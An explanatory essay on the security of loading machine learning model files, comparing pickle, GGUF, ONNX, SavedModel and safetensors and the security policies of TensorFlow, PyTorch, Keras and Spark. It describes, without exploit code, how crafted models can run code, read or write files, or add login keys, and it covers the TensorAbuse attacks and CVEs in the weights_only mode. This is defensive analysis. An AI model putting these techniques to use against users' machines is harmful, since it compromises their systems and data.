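# Whether loading a model file should count as running untrusted code

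## What a model file contains and how opening one can cause harm

A machine learning model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and a description of the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers save the weights, and often the description, in a model file so that other people can use the model without training it again. Much of this sharing happens through hubs, which are websites where people publish and download models. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, one of the most popular hubs, hosts more than 2.1 million models.

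A downloaded model does nothing until a runtime opens it. A runtime is software, such as TensorFlow, PyTorch or llama.cpp, that loads the file and runs the model. Users usually know little about who published the file, which makes the model untrusted. A few publishers are hostile. Researchers cited by Digregorio and colleagues monitored Hugging Face for three months and found 91 malicious models. A crafted model is one deliberately built to make the runtime that opens it misbehave.

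Runtime maintainers disagree about their responsibility to users who open model files. Some hold that loading an untrusted model is the same as running an untrusted program, while others promise that their software will read any file safely. They disagree partly because "model file" covers everything from a table of numbers to something very close to an ordinary program.

### From download to first output

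One example of a model file format is GGUF, which llama.cpp and related programs use to run language models on ordinary computers. The ggml project publishes the specification, which lays out the file roughly in the order a runtime reads it. The first four bytes spell "GGUF". They are followed by a version number, the number of weight arrays and the number of settings. The settings come next and include the name of the model's architecture (its general design), the number of layers and usually the vocabulary. A table of contents then lists each array's name, its dimensions (up to four), its number type and its offset, which is the distance from the start of the weight data to the start of the array. The weights fill the rest of the file.

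The runtime checks the opening bytes, reads the counts and sets aside memory for that many entries. It then calculates the size of each array. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers at two bytes each takes 33,554,432 bytes, so the runtime reads that many bytes starting at the array's offset. This process of rebuilding objects in memory from a file's bytes is called deserialization. Once the weights are in place, the runtime assembles a computation graph, which is a list of operations and the connections between them. It then turns the user's prompt into numbers and runs the operations to produce the first piece of output.

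Whoever made the file supplied nearly every number in that sequence. Keys treats this as the central problem in the 2026 conference talk *AI Security at Scale*, because the runtime uses offsets and shapes from the file to determine memory allocations, loop limits and memory addresses. Checking each field separately is not enough, since two fields can each be valid and still contradict each other.

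### From pure numbers to full programs

The main formats differ in how much of the model comes from the file and how much comes from the user's own software. The table below lists them in order, from files that contain only numbers to files that contain full programs.

| Format | What the file holds besides weights | Source of the list of operations | What the format lets a file do |
|---|---|---|---|
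| safetensors | A short description of each array | The user's software | Fill arrays with numbers |
| GGUF | Settings, vocabulary, often a chat template | The runtime | The same, and format the conversation |
| ONNX | A computation graph | The file | Run a limited set of operators; load weights from neighbouring files |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | A computation graph and optional extra files | The file | Run a much wider set of operators, some of which read and write files |
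| pickle | Instructions for rebuilding Python objects | The file or the user's software | Call any function that Python can find |

Safetensors is a very simple format. According to its documentation, a file contains eight bytes giving the length of a header, then the header, then the weights. The header is in JSON, a common text format for structured data. It lists each array's number type, shape, and start and end positions, and can include free-form notes. The project tells users on PyTorch's *Safetensors* page that loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code on your machine". That is true of the format, but a serious enough bug in the software that reads the file could still allow code to run.

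Model weights are useless without code that uses them. Digregorio and colleagues argue that weights-only formats mostly shift the question of trust to that code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) describes one common way the code reaches users. A publisher puts Python files next to the weights, and the loading library runs them if the user turns on an option named `trust_remote_code`. Those files can be harmful even when the weights are harmless and stored in the safetensors format.

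With GGUF, the runtime already contains the code for each architecture it supports, so the file only has to name the one its model uses. The ggml specification mentions a stored computation graph as a possible future extension. GGUF is not quite pure data, though, because many files carry a chat template that the runtime has to interpret. The template is a short text, written in the template language Jinja, that arranges a conversation in the form the model expects.

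ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks, stores the graph, so the runtime carries out a list of operations that a stranger wrote. Because those operations come from a restricted set, Digregorio and colleagues think arbitrary code execution is unlikely, though they note that external libraries can add operators. A SavedModel also stores a graph, but TensorFlow's standard operations can access files. For *Machine Learning Models are Code* (2023), researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used only those operations to build SavedModels that read files, wrote files and listed the contents of folders. They could not store Python code in the graph, but an attacker with operations like these may not need to.

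A file in pickle, Python's built-in storage format, is a series of instructions for rebuilding objects, and an instruction can name a function for Python to look up and call. The file carries only the function's name, but every Python installation includes functions that can delete files and start other programs, and a malicious file can name one of those. Python's *pickle* documentation warns that malicious data can "execute arbitrary code during unpickling" and tells users never to open a pickle from an untrusted source.

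The danger depends on the software that opens the file as well as on the format. JSON runs nothing by itself, but Keras, a toolkit for building neural networks, stores a model's structure in JSON, and Digregorio and colleagues found that Keras would look up and call Python functions that the JSON named. Software can also reduce the danger. PyTorch, for example, can open pickles with a restricted reader that rebuilds only arrays and simple values.

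### Four kinds of harm

The first kind of harm comes from code that runs by design when a file is loaded. Suppose a biology student downloads a bird-song classifier as a pickle file. As the file loads, one of its instructions calls a function that sends the student's saved passwords to a stranger. The classifier then works perfectly. Calling functions is part of what pickle does, so Python has not malfunctioned and no update will help.

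File access that the format permits is narrower, but it too can happen without any bug. A company might run customers' SavedModels on its servers and send back the results. A customer could then upload a model whose graph reads a file of database passwords and returns the contents as its prediction, using only operations that work as documented. Formats differ in how much access they permit, and in ONNX, reading a file elsewhere on the disk would be a bug. According to ONNX's *External Data* page, a model may keep its weights in a separate file, which it names by a path relative to its own folder, and the path may not lead upwards out of that folder. ONNX's *External Data Security* document describes ways around this rule, such as a link that looks like a weights file but leads to a sensitive system file, and the checks that maintainers have added against them.

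Memory corruption always involves a bug that lets a program read or write outside the area of memory it has set aside. Suppose an offset in a GGUF chat model points past the end of the weight data, and the runtime does not compare the offset with the size of the file. The runtime then reads whatever lies there and most likely crashes. If the bug causes a write instead of a read, a skilled attacker can sometimes run their own code. An array's dimensions can also cause memory corruption. If they multiply to more than the largest number the program can hold, the result wraps round to a small one, and the program reserves a small area and copies a large array into it.

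Even simple formats have had this sort of gap. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) audited safetensors and found that the library did not check array offsets against the total size of the data, and that its size calculations could overflow. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reported that the auditors had found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) describes a test that altered valid GGUF files from four model families and then ran a fuzzer for 24 hours, without detecting any memory corruption. A fuzzer feeds a program many variations of an input and watches for failures. The result is mildly reassuring about the parser, the part of the runtime that reads the file's structure, though the paper notes that flaws may remain in states the fuzzer never reached.

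It also leaves out everything that happens after loading. Keys describes a case in GPTQModel, a tool for compressed models, where values from a model file caused an out-of-bounds read on the graphics processor when the software unpacked the weights. A runtime can parse a file without error and still corrupt memory when it starts to compute.

Resource exhaustion means making a program use so much memory or time that it stops working. A hospital's server might load new image-sorting models overnight, including one that is a few kilobytes long but gives the length of its weights as several petabytes. The server tries to reserve the memory, fails, and sorts no scans until somebody restarts it in the morning, even though nobody has stolen anything or taken control. ONNX maintainers fixed one such case by comparing the stated length with the file's actual size before reading, and safetensors limits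 its header to 100 megabytes. These limits stop absurd figures but are less useful against a model that is merely very large, since legitimate models can also fill a machine's memory.

### Program or photograph

Throughout the dispute, people compare model files to scripts and to photographs. If someone runs a stranger's Python script and loses their files, nobody reports a flaw in Python, because Python worked as intended and the mistake was running the script. But people routinely open pictures from strangers, and if a crafted picture lets an attacker take over the viewer, the viewer has a flaw that its maintainers have to fix.

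The question, then, is this: when an untrusted model causes harm through a runtime, is the harm a defect in the runtime, which its maintainers should repair and announce, or a consequence of the user's decision to open the file? If opening a model is like running a program, the user bears the risk. If it is like opening a photograph, the software should survive any file. One project can apply both standards. TensorFlow equates untrusted models with untrusted code, yet its security policy counts PNG, BMP and GIF pictures as safe to accept from anyone. (JPEG, the usual format for actual photographs, is not on the list.)

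The answer may differ among the four kinds of harm. If a format already lets a file run any command, a memory bug adds little to what an attacker could do anyway, so treating it as an ordinary bug makes some sense. In a format that holds only numbers, the same bug may be the attacker's only way to run code. Maintainers can also take responsibility for the safety of reading a file but not of running the model.

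Calling something a program also doesn't settle who carries the risk. Web browsers run programs from strangers on almost every page, inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can read, write or reach over the network. Browser makers treat an escape from the sandbox as their own flaw, which they can do because they built it. An older version of TensorFlow's policy, which HiddenLayer quotes, states that "TensorFlow itself is not a sandbox", which leaves the user to provide one.

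Maintainers give their answer in a published security policy, which states what the project treats as a vulnerability and how to report one. A good policy is based on a threat model, a description of the attackers and attacks the software is meant to withstand. The threat model in ONNX (2026) is unusually explicit. It covers an attacker who supplies a malicious model file. The project takes responsibility for memory safety while the `onnx` package parses that file, but treats resource exhaustion as out of scope.

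When researchers find a vulnerability, it may receive a CVE, a public identifier that scanners and patching tools use to track it. Organisations called CNAs assign these identifiers, and the CNA is often the company or project that makes the software. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy", so the wording of a project's policy can affect whether a bug gets a CVE. If someone contests that a published CVE describes a vulnerability, the record can carry the label "disputed".

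Many records also have a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10. The Keras flaw described above, in which a JSON file could name functions for Keras to call, became CVE-2025-1550. Google was the CNA, and the score was 7.3, which falls in the "high" range (7.0 to 8.9) in the current versions of the scale. *Vulnerability Metrics*, from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, cautions that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The 7.3 rates how serious the flaw is, not how likely a Keras user is to come across a file that exploits it.

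## TensorFlow: a model is a program

The security policy for TensorFlow, Google's machine learning framework, puts nearly all the responsibility for an untrusted model on the person who runs it. Developers describe a model as a computation graph, and TensorFlow executes the graph's operations much as an interpreter executes the lines of a script. The policy therefore states that using untrusted models or graphs is "equivalent to running untrusted code", and most of its other clauses apply that statement to particular cases.

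### What counts as a vulnerability

The maintainers treat a problem as a vulnerability only when it arises in a use that the policy describes as safe. Running a stranger's model is not such a use, and the maintainers tell anyone who needs to do it to use a sandbox. If a stranger's SavedModel damages someone's computer through a bug in TensorFlow, they may still fix the bug, but they do not treat it as a vulnerability.

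Under a separate rule for memory corruption, a bug in one of TensorFlow's operations can count as a vulnerability only if it is "reachable and exploitable through production-grade, benign models". The policy doesn't define "production-grade", but the phrase presumably means a model that somebody would really deploy, rather than one a researcher built to trigger the bug. "Benign" implies that the model's author was honest, so the attack has to come through the data. Suppose a museum runs its own model to label photographs that visitors upload, and one visitor sends a picture whose odd dimensions make an operation write outside its memory. The bug could count as a vulnerability in TensorFlow, but it would not if the visitor had supplied the model instead of the picture.

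One advisory from March 2023 is close to the museum case. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Tensorflow package* describes a single-layer model that works well on ordinary inputs but crashes when an input has a dimension of zero. Nobody had tampered with the model. But there was no sign of memory corruption, and a single-layer model is hardly production-grade, so it is unclear how the current wording would apply to the same report.

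People who report memory corruption also have to show more than a crash. Under the policy, they must "demonstrate an exploit against one of Alphabet's models" on tfhub.dev, the address of a hub called TensorFlow Hub. (Alphabet is Google's parent company.) They must also explain who could use the flaw, what that person would gain and how the attack breaks the policy's assumptions. A fuzzer can find crashes with little supervision, but turning a crash into a working attack takes skill and time. The bug may also be in an operation that a hospital's legitimate model uses but none of Alphabet's models do. The address is also out of date, since Digregorio and colleagues report that TensorFlow Hub moved fully to Kaggle Models, another hub, in 2023.

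A company may run models from several customers on one TensorFlow server, and one customer's model may use so much memory that they all stop working. The maintainers don't consider this a vulnerability, because a model can use up a machine's resources in many ways and operators can protect themselves with rate limits, access controls and monitors that restart a broken server. Operators are also responsible for keeping customers from accessing each other's data. In the policy, the maintainers warn that there are "no good ways to detect malicious models", so they recommend a sandbox here too.

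TensorFlow's maintainers apply the same reasoning to smaller issues. Eager mode, which developers use for testing, skips some checks on array shapes. The maintainers rate the security impact as low because an attacker would need to control the model to exploit the missing checks, and anyone who controls the model can already run code.

The policy makes one exception for compiling a model, which means translating its graph into faster machine instructions before running it. Compiling "should be safe" if the user goes through the entry points that TensorFlow's compiler documentation recommends. This assurance evidently doesn't extend to running an untrusted graph. It also doesn't cover some of the compiler's testing and debugging tools, and the policy advises caution when using them with untrusted models.

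### Checkpoints and input formats

Unlike a SavedModel, a checkpoint holds only weights, which the user loads into a graph they already have. People mainly use checkpoints to save progress during training, but also share them.

Under the policy, a checkpoint's danger depends on what the surrounding code does with its values. Most models only multiply and add them, so a hostile but well-formed checkpoint should do nothing worse than produce bad predictions. But some programs also store other things in their variables. A speech recogniser, for example, might store the name of the folder where it writes its transcripts. A stranger's checkpoint could replace that name with the name of a system folder, and the user's own trusted code would then write the transcripts there.

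An older version of TensorFlow's policy gives the example of a graph with two branches, one harmless and one unsafe, and a stored value that selects between them. Whoever provides the checkpoint sets that value, so they can trigger the unsafe branch without changing the graph. The older version says that graphs "can contain vulnerabilities of their own" and advises anyone who accepts checkpoints from users to audit the graph first.

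TensorFlow has different rules for data that a user feeds to a model. It considers eight formats safe to accept from untrusted sources: PNG, BMP and GIF images, WAV audio, CSV tables, two kinds of unformatted bytes (RAW and RAW_PADDED) and PROTO. Data in any other format needs a sandbox. The policy gives the example of a malicious video that exploits a flaw in video-handling code to run the attacker's instructions.

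The maintainers chose these formats based on the "security history" of the libraries that read them, but TensorFlow's own security advisories include crashes from GIF files in 2018, 2019 and 2023, an out-of-bounds memory read caused by a BMP file in 2018, and a 2022 flaw in which the PNG reader used memory it had already freed. "Safe" is therefore best understood as the maintainers' commitment to treat such bugs as vulnerabilities when they turn up.

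The PROTO entry covers data that a model receives as input in protocol buffers, Google's general format for structured data. It doesn't cover a SavedModel's graph, although the graph is also stored in protocol buffers, because the danger there comes from executing what the graph describes.

### What a graph can do without any bug

TensorFlow's graphs can do much more than arithmetic, so calling a model a program is more than a figure of speech. According to the older policy, a graph may read and write files, exchange data over a network and start other processes, all with the permissions of the TensorFlow process. If a researcher runs TensorFlow under their normal account, the graph can open any file the researcher can open.

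These abilities have legitimate uses. A training graph may need to read a folder of images, and a large model may run on several machines that have to communicate. TensorFlow has no means of checking whether a file operation serves the user or an attacker, so it reads whichever file the graph specifies.

HiddenLayer's researchers built their SavedModels from a few such operations. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) later searched for them systematically in *My model is malware to you*, and called their attack TensorAbuse. TensorFlow offers programmers thousands of functions, or APIs, but only some of them leave an operation in the saved file. An attacker needs these "persistent" APIs, since the rest disappear when the model is saved. Zhu and Chen's team developed one technique to identify persistent APIs and another that used large language models to analyse and classify what each one could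 do.

The researchers applied both techniques to TensorFlow 2.15.0 and found 1,083 persistent APIs with five main capabilities, among them file access and network messaging. They needed only 20 of these APIs to make five building blocks, which they combined into four complete attacks. One leaked a file, one revealed the victim's network address, one ran arbitrary code and one gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

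A SavedModel can't carry Python code, so the third attack works indirectly. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), which reran all four attacks, explains that the model writes a new Python file that takes the place of a widely used library. The attacker's code then runs when another program on the machine imports that library. In the remote-access attack, the model adds the attacker's key to the victim's list of accepted logins. In both cases TensorFlow only writes a file, and other software later runs the code or accepts the key. This is why the maintainers tell users to assume that a graph "effectively executes arbitrary code" even though no single operation has to do so.

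Zhu and colleagues also found that Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, a tool that searches model files for dangerous contents, detected none of the four attacks. *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) offers a likely reason. Scanners can easily spot operations whose names make their purpose clear, such as ReadFile and WriteFile. But other operations, such as those for printing or debugging, can reach files or the network as a side effect, and a scanner that works from a list of suspicious names misses them.

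That finding also weakens a defence the older policy considered, which was to allow only a few safe operations. The policy called this possible in theory but still recommended a sandbox. If a printing operation can write a file, somebody has to work out everything each operation can do before allowing it, and do so again when TensorFlow changes.

Monitoring the model while it runs looks more promising. The monitor in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* detected all four TensorAbuse attacks, though four published attacks make a small test. Each attack was triggered by inference, when the model processes an input and produces an answer, and not by loading the file. A user who loaded one of these SavedModels but never ran it would therefore be unharmed, whereas a hostile pickle can do all its harm during loading.

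### The same premise once led to a different rule

TensorFlow's maintainers called models programs long before they adopted the current rule on memory corruption. A copy of the older policy, found in a software package from 26 November 2019, already included the instruction to run untrusted models in a sandbox. However, its definition of a vulnerability was quite different.

Under the older TensorFlow policy, an operation had a vulnerability if it could do something outside its specification, regardless of who wrote the model. In the maintainers' examples, a FileWriter that writes a file is not a vulnerability, even if the user regrets the result, because it is meant to write files. MatMul is meant to multiply matrices, so if a graph can use it to run arbitrary code, TensorFlow has a vulnerability. The policy also classed as a vulnerability any bug that makes TensorFlow read or write memory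 that belongs to something else, or crash instead of stopping properly.

A graph may need more memory than the machine has. Under the older policy, a sudden crash in that case was a fault in TensorFlow. If TensorFlow stopped with a proper error message instead, it had behaved correctly, and any resulting outage was a weakness of the service built around it.

Official records show the maintainers applying this rule to crafted models. GCVE's *CVE-2021-29591* (2021) describes a flaw in TensorFlow Lite, the version for phones and other small devices. The software did not check whether parts of a graph referred back to one another in a loop, so an attacker could craft a model that ran forever or used up the stack, a region of memory. OSV's *PYSEC 2026 752* describes a flaw fixed in versions 2.7.1 and 2.8.0. By altering a SavedModel on disk, an attacker could make TensorFlow crash while converting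 the graph to another internal form and, in some circumstances, read or write outside its memory. The maintainers found these problems by fuzzing, expected that more existed and promised to patch those "as they are discovered".

Neither flaw would be likely to qualify under the current policy, because the attacker supplies the model in both cases. The maintainers probably rewrote the policy between early 2023 and spring 2024, since HiddenLayer quoted the older wording in 2023 and a copy of the new TensorFlow text was online by 20 May 2024. If HiddenLayer was working from an outdated copy, the change could have come earlier.

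The security policy's wording on fixes also changed. The older policy described an advisory for each vulnerability and, where possible, fixes for every release up to a year old. In the current one, the maintainers say they will generally batch fixes into a quarterly release. The release notes for version 2.11.1, reproduced on ecosyste.ms, recommend updating to the latest version and leave users who don't update to patch the vulnerabilities themselves.

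### From 201 CVEs a year to one

Over roughly the same period, new TensorFlow CVEs almost stopped appearing. The middle column below comes from stack.watch, a website that counts CVEs by product. The right-hand column comes from TensorFlow's own numbered advisories, the last of which is the twentieth issued in 2023.

| Year | CVEs according to stack.watch | TensorFlow's own advisories |
|---|---|---|
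| 2020 | 35 | 34 |
| 2021 | 201 | 200 |
| 2022 | 164 | 170 |
| 2023 | 22 | 20 |
| 2024 | 1 | – |
| 2025 | 2 | – |

The two counts agree closely enough to trust the overall pattern. For 2022, the project's list has at least three pairs of entries with identical titles, which may explain part of the gap. For 2023, the project's list lacks two records that the tracker includes, the single-layer crash described above and a flaw listed under TensorFlow's Java code. *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities*, a separate site, gives a total of 432 since 2019, which matches the tracker's total when the tracker's seven for 2019 are included.

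According to Safety CLI's *PyPi* (2024), the developers fixed the bug behind the only 2024 CVE on 30 May 2023, but the CVE wasn't published until 30 July 2024, after Safety CLI's staff noticed that it had never appeared. Of the two CVEs from 2025, one concerns random results from a compiled model and the other concerns a server that crashes on malformed requests, so neither involves a crafted model. The tracker shows none for 2026, but *TensorFlow — Vulnerabilities & Security Advisories* lists one from 20 February, a problem with how TensorFlow finds a supporting library.

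The new policy may explain the fall in CVEs, but the evidence is inconclusive. If crashes from crafted models no longer count as vulnerabilities, fewer of them should receive CVEs. The timing roughly fits, and a few bug reports are consistent with this explanation. On 25 March 2023, TensorFlow's maintainers published a CVE for a crash in an operation called RandomShuffle. A report dated 31 March on huntr, a site that pays rewards for security bugs, describes the same type of crash in RandomIndexShuffle and is marked "not applicable". Several crash reports from February 2024 are marked "informative". The listing doesn't include reasons for these decisions, which could reflect huntr's own rules.

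None of these sources shows that the policy caused the fall. The decline was also abrupt. All but one of the tracker's CVEs for 2023 date from late March, and almost none came afterwards. The policy's new text could date from any point in a period of more than a year, so it may have come before or after the drop.

Another possible explanation is that the numbers depended on a few busy people. Neophytos Christou of Brown University is credited, alone or with others, on 36 of the 170 advisories in 2022, and TensorFlow's own staff found another 39. Much of the 2021 list comes from two teams at the Chinese companies Baidu and Qihoo 360. A team that runs a fuzzer on hundreds of operations can produce dozens of reports in a few months, and the count drops when the team moves to another project or runs out of easily found bugs. The new policy may have discouraged such teams, or they may have left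 anyway.

The large number of earlier CVEs also doesn't show that users were under attack. Many describe a division by zero, or an internal check that stopped the program when an operation received an invalid argument. Some of these would matter only to programmers who crashed their own software. A crafted model could trigger others. Black Hat's *AIModel-mutator* (2021) presents a tool that generated models for 66 known TensorFlow CVEs and found six new vulnerabilities.

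Still, *Google tensorflow Vulnerabilities* shows none of the 432 in the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. It also lists 260 with a public exploit. The catalogue covers only flaws known to have been used in attacks, so absence from it is modest evidence, but it is about what one would expect if TensorFlow's reasoning is right. An attacker who can persuade someone to run a SavedModel can already use file and network operations, so has little reason to exploit a difficult memory bug.

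### How far the argument reaches

TensorFlow's case is strongest for a user who runs a stranger's SavedModel with no protection. TensorAbuse did not depend on memory corruption, so fixing every memory bug in TensorFlow would leave all four attacks working. Issuing a CVE for each crafted-model crash could mislead this user into thinking that the latest update makes the file safe to run. No update can do that while the format includes operations that write files.

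The case also holds for users who run models in a sandbox, as advised. A good sandbox is designed on the assumption that everything inside it is hostile, so it places the same limits on an attacker who takes over the TensorFlow process through a memory bug as on one who just uses the operations TensorFlow provides.

Memory bugs matter to people between those two users, who take partial precautions. A company might accept SavedModels from customers but, after checking what each operation can reach, reject any graph with operations outside a short list of arithmetic ones. A memory bug in MatMul would then be a customer's only way to run code on the company's server, and it would make the list useless. The older policy's MatMul rule protected this company, but the current policy doesn't unless the same bug can also be exploited through a model that isn't malicious.

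Someone who only wants to inspect or convert a model is in a similar position. The flaw in OSV's record took effect while TensorFlow was translating the graph, before it ran any of the graph's operations. "Models are programs" is a poor excuse for such a failure, because people expect to open a suspicious script in a text editor without running it, and they would consider an editor defective if it let the script take control.

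The policy is hardest to justify for checkpoints. The maintainers say that a checkpoint's danger depends on the user's code, and most checkpoints contain nothing that resembles instructions. Yet the list of discouraged uses includes running untrusted checkpoints, so a memory bug in the code that reads them does not count as a vulnerability. TensorFlow published an advisory in 2018 about a checkpoint file that caused a read outside the proper memory, and another in 2021 about missing checks during checkpoint loading. A user who combines their own audited graph with a stranger's weights has avoided the programs that the policy warns about, and the argument from SavedModel does not justify leaving them exposed to such bugs.

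One individual's report on Hugging Face describes how a SavedModel can point to files on the victim's computer and expose their contents if an application reads them. The author acknowledges that TensorFlow's maintainers may consider the problem out of scope, because their guidance treats untrusted models as untrusted code.

### Apache Spark extends the claim to everyone

Apache Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data across many computers, has adopted and broadened TensorFlow's premise that a model is a program. Its *Spark ML Model Security* describes loading a model as "fundamentally equivalent to loading and executing code". Spark's models often contain stored objects and processing steps as well as weights, and Spark evaluates these both when it loads a model and when it runs one. A malicious model could do more damage in Spark because it may run on several machines in a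 cluster at once.

The maintainers extend the principle beyond their own software, writing that it "applies equally to scikit-learn, PyTorch, TensorFlow, and other modern ML ecosystems". This has some support, since all three frameworks have a format that can run code by design, and PyTorch's policy also calls models programs. But "equally" goes too far. Digregorio and colleagues point out that users of scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, can export many models to the more restricted ONNX format. TensorFlow's checkpoints and PyTorch's restricted reader are also exceptions. How much a stranger's file can do depends on its format and how the user opens it, and a single rule for whole frameworks hides that choice from users.

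Spark's maintainers are also more explicit than TensorFlow's about who carries the risk. They write that security "ultimately lies with the end user or deploying organization" and that frameworks can offer safeguards but no guarantee. They recommend loading models only from verified sources, running them in isolation, restricting their access to files, networks and passwords, and checking digital signatures or hashes (short fingerprints of a file's contents). A matching hash proves only that the file is the one its publisher released, so it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher.

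## PyTorch and Keras: loading modes that promise safety

PyTorch's *Security Policy* starts from the same premise as TensorFlow's. It states that "Pytorch models are programs", equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code, and recommends a sandbox. But it also makes an exception that TensorFlow's policy lacks. The maintainers consider opening a file with PyTorch's loading function, `torch.load`, "secure to our knowledge" if the user sets the option `weights_only=True`.

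That wording comes from the policy that shipped with version 2.6, and even then the policy was cautious. The maintainers added that the mode has a "significantly larger surface of attack" than safetensors, which they rank as the safest choice. They also write that loading an untrusted checkpoint with the option off "MUST never be done".

A PyTorch model consists of weights and the Python code that uses them, and the two can come from different places. A student who wants a standard image classifier can take the code from a well-known library and only the weights from a stranger. The stranger then supplies numbers and no program, provided that the weights-only mode of `torch.load` really accepts nothing else. PyTorch's maintainers recommend distributing weights and code separately. If the student also runs the stranger's Python code, the weights-only mode doesn't protect against it.

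The maintainers have fixed failures of the safe mode, `weights_only`, and published advisories about them, although their policy, read literally, would not count such failures as vulnerabilities. The policy says that none of the topics under the heading "Using Pytorch Securely" count as vulnerabilities, and its statement about `weights_only` is under that heading.

### How loading a pickle runs code, and how PyTorch restricts it

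`torch.load` needs a restricted mode because PyTorch saves models with pickle. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*, a saved file is a ZIP archive. Inside it, a pickle called `data.pkl` describes the saved object, usually a state dict, which maps the name of each set of weights to its array. The arrays' values are in separate files in a folder called `data`.

The instructions in a pickle work on a stack, a pile of values in which each new value goes on top. To rebuild an array, one instruction names a PyTorch function that assembles arrays. Python imports the function's module and puts the function on the stack. Further instructions add the function's arguments, such as the array's shape and the file that holds its numbers. A call instruction then runs the function on those arguments and leaves the finished array on the stack. Python doesn't check which function the pickle names,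 so the same steps can start another program.

With `weights_only=True`, PyTorch replaces Python's reader with its own, defined in *_weights_only_unpickler.py*, which limits the risky instructions. When a file names a function or type, the reader looks it up in a table of approved names and never imports anything. In version 2.6, the table contains PyTorch's array and number types, about a dozen functions for rebuilding arrays, and a few basic Python types such as sets. Any other name stops the load with an error.

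The reader checks the table again before it calls a function or creates an object. It also restricts which objects a file can modify and rejects any instruction it doesn't recognise. A file that tries to start another program should therefore fail as soon as it names the function that would do so.

Some legitimate models contain other types, so users can add names to the table. PyTorch always blocks names from four modules, including `os` and `sys`, which give access to the operating system and to Python's internals. Users decide whether to trust any other name. A helper function lists the unapproved names in a file without loading it, but according to the documentation, the function can miss types that the file constructs during loading.

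### From option to default

PyTorch's *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`* introduced the option but left it off by default, so anyone who wanted the protection had to know to turn it on. PyTorch began warning that the default would change in version 2.4, and the restricted mode became the default in version 2.6.

In November 2024, PyTorch developer Mikayla Gawarecki announced the new default in *torch.load is being flipped to use weights_only=True*. Gawarecki called ordinary pickle loading "inherently unsafe" and pointed to a recent attack at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. An intern there had disrupted training on a large cluster, partly by inserting malicious code into model checkpoints. Gawarecki claimed only that the new default would "incrementally improve the safety" of loading.

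The change broke some older files. Many people used to save an entire model object instead of a state dict, and such an object usually includes types that are not in the table. Suppose a biologist downloads a cell-counting model that was saved this way. The load fails, and the error message lists two remedies, meant only for users who trust the source: turning `weights_only` off or approving the missing types. PyTorch's documentation recommends the first for old files of this kind. The biologist can therefore get the model working by changing one word, but this removes all the protection.

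Other libraries may make this choice for their users. PyTorch Lightning, a library for organising model training, does not enforce the restricted mode, according to CERT/CC, which coordinates vulnerability disclosure. Kasimir Schulz of HiddenLayer reported five vulnerabilities in Lightning. In one, Lightning passes checkpoints to `torch.load` without requiring safe loading, and in another it calls Python's pickle module directly.

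PyTorch users can guard against the first problem with the setting `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD`, which turns on the restricted mode for every call to `torch.load`, even when a library specifies the unsafe mode. The setting doesn't help with the second problem, because that code doesn't go through `torch.load`.

### Two flaws in the restricted mode

On 18 April 2025, an advisory reported that a crafted file could run commands even when loaded with `weights_only=True` (CVE-2025-32434). In the report, which OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) reproduces, the researcher Ji'an Zhou argued that people who knew the danger of ordinary loading would rely on this mode because PyTorch's documentation presented it as safe. Zhou didn't have to argue about whether a model is a program, because the maintainers had already said what the mode should prevent.

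OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) rates the flaw critical, with a score of 9.3, and lists PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier as affected. The maintainers fixed it in version 2.6.0.

Fedora, a Linux distribution, adapted the fix for PyTorch 2.5.1 in *CVE 2025 32434 ported.patch*. With this patch, PyTorch refuses to open files in an old `.tar` format when `weights_only` is on. This suggests that the flaw was in an older way of loading files that the restrictions didn't fully cover, and probably not in the table of approved names. The maintainers seem to have blocked that older method instead of trying to make it safe.

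In all the affected versions, the restricted mode was off by default, so the flaw mattered only to people who had turned the mode on or whose software had done so for them. Everyone else was loading ordinary pickles, which can run an attacker's code without any flaw.

The second advisory, OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026), appeared on 27 January and again credits Zhou. It describes memory corruption in the restricted reader itself, which could allow an attacker to run code. The flaw, CVE-2026-24747, has a score of 8.8 and affects every version before 2.10.0, which fixes it.

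The reader lacked two checks. One was to confirm that an object is a dictionary before running the instruction that sets a dictionary entry, so a crafted file could apply that instruction to an object of another type. The source code for version 2.6 shows this gap, although it does confirm that an object is a list before adding an item to it.

PyTorch also did not check the size of the data. The pickle records how many numbers each stored block contains, but the numbers themselves are in a separate file. If the pickle gives the count as a million four-byte numbers and the file holds ten, PyTorch has 40 bytes of data for an array that is supposed to be 4,000,000 bytes long. Using that array could access memory far past the data, where something else is stored. An attacker can exploit either missing check without naming a forbidden function, so the table of approved names does not prevent these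 attacks.

The two scores are not directly comparable because they use different versions of CVSS. The 2025 assessment also assumes that the victim doesn't have to do anything, while the 2026 one assumes that the victim has to act. In both cases, a person or program has to load the file.

An advisory may not reach every affected user. People install PyTorch from Python's package index under the name `torch`, and the 2025 record uses that name. The 2026 record, as revised that February, names `pytorch` and lists only versions 0.1.2 and 1.0.2. A scanner that relied on this entry alone could miss a vulnerable installation. Updates can also be slow to arrive. Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists as vulnerable versions 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, which two Debian releases include. Version 2.6.0 is the one that fixed the 2025 flaw.

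### The maintainers narrow the promise

On 27 October 2025, between the two advisories, PyTorch's Gawarecki added the limitations of `weights_only` to the security policy and the documentation. According to the documentation for version 2.13, the mode doesn't protect against denial of service, including resource exhaustion. The maintainers write that they "try to prevent" memory corruption during loading but that it might still be possible.

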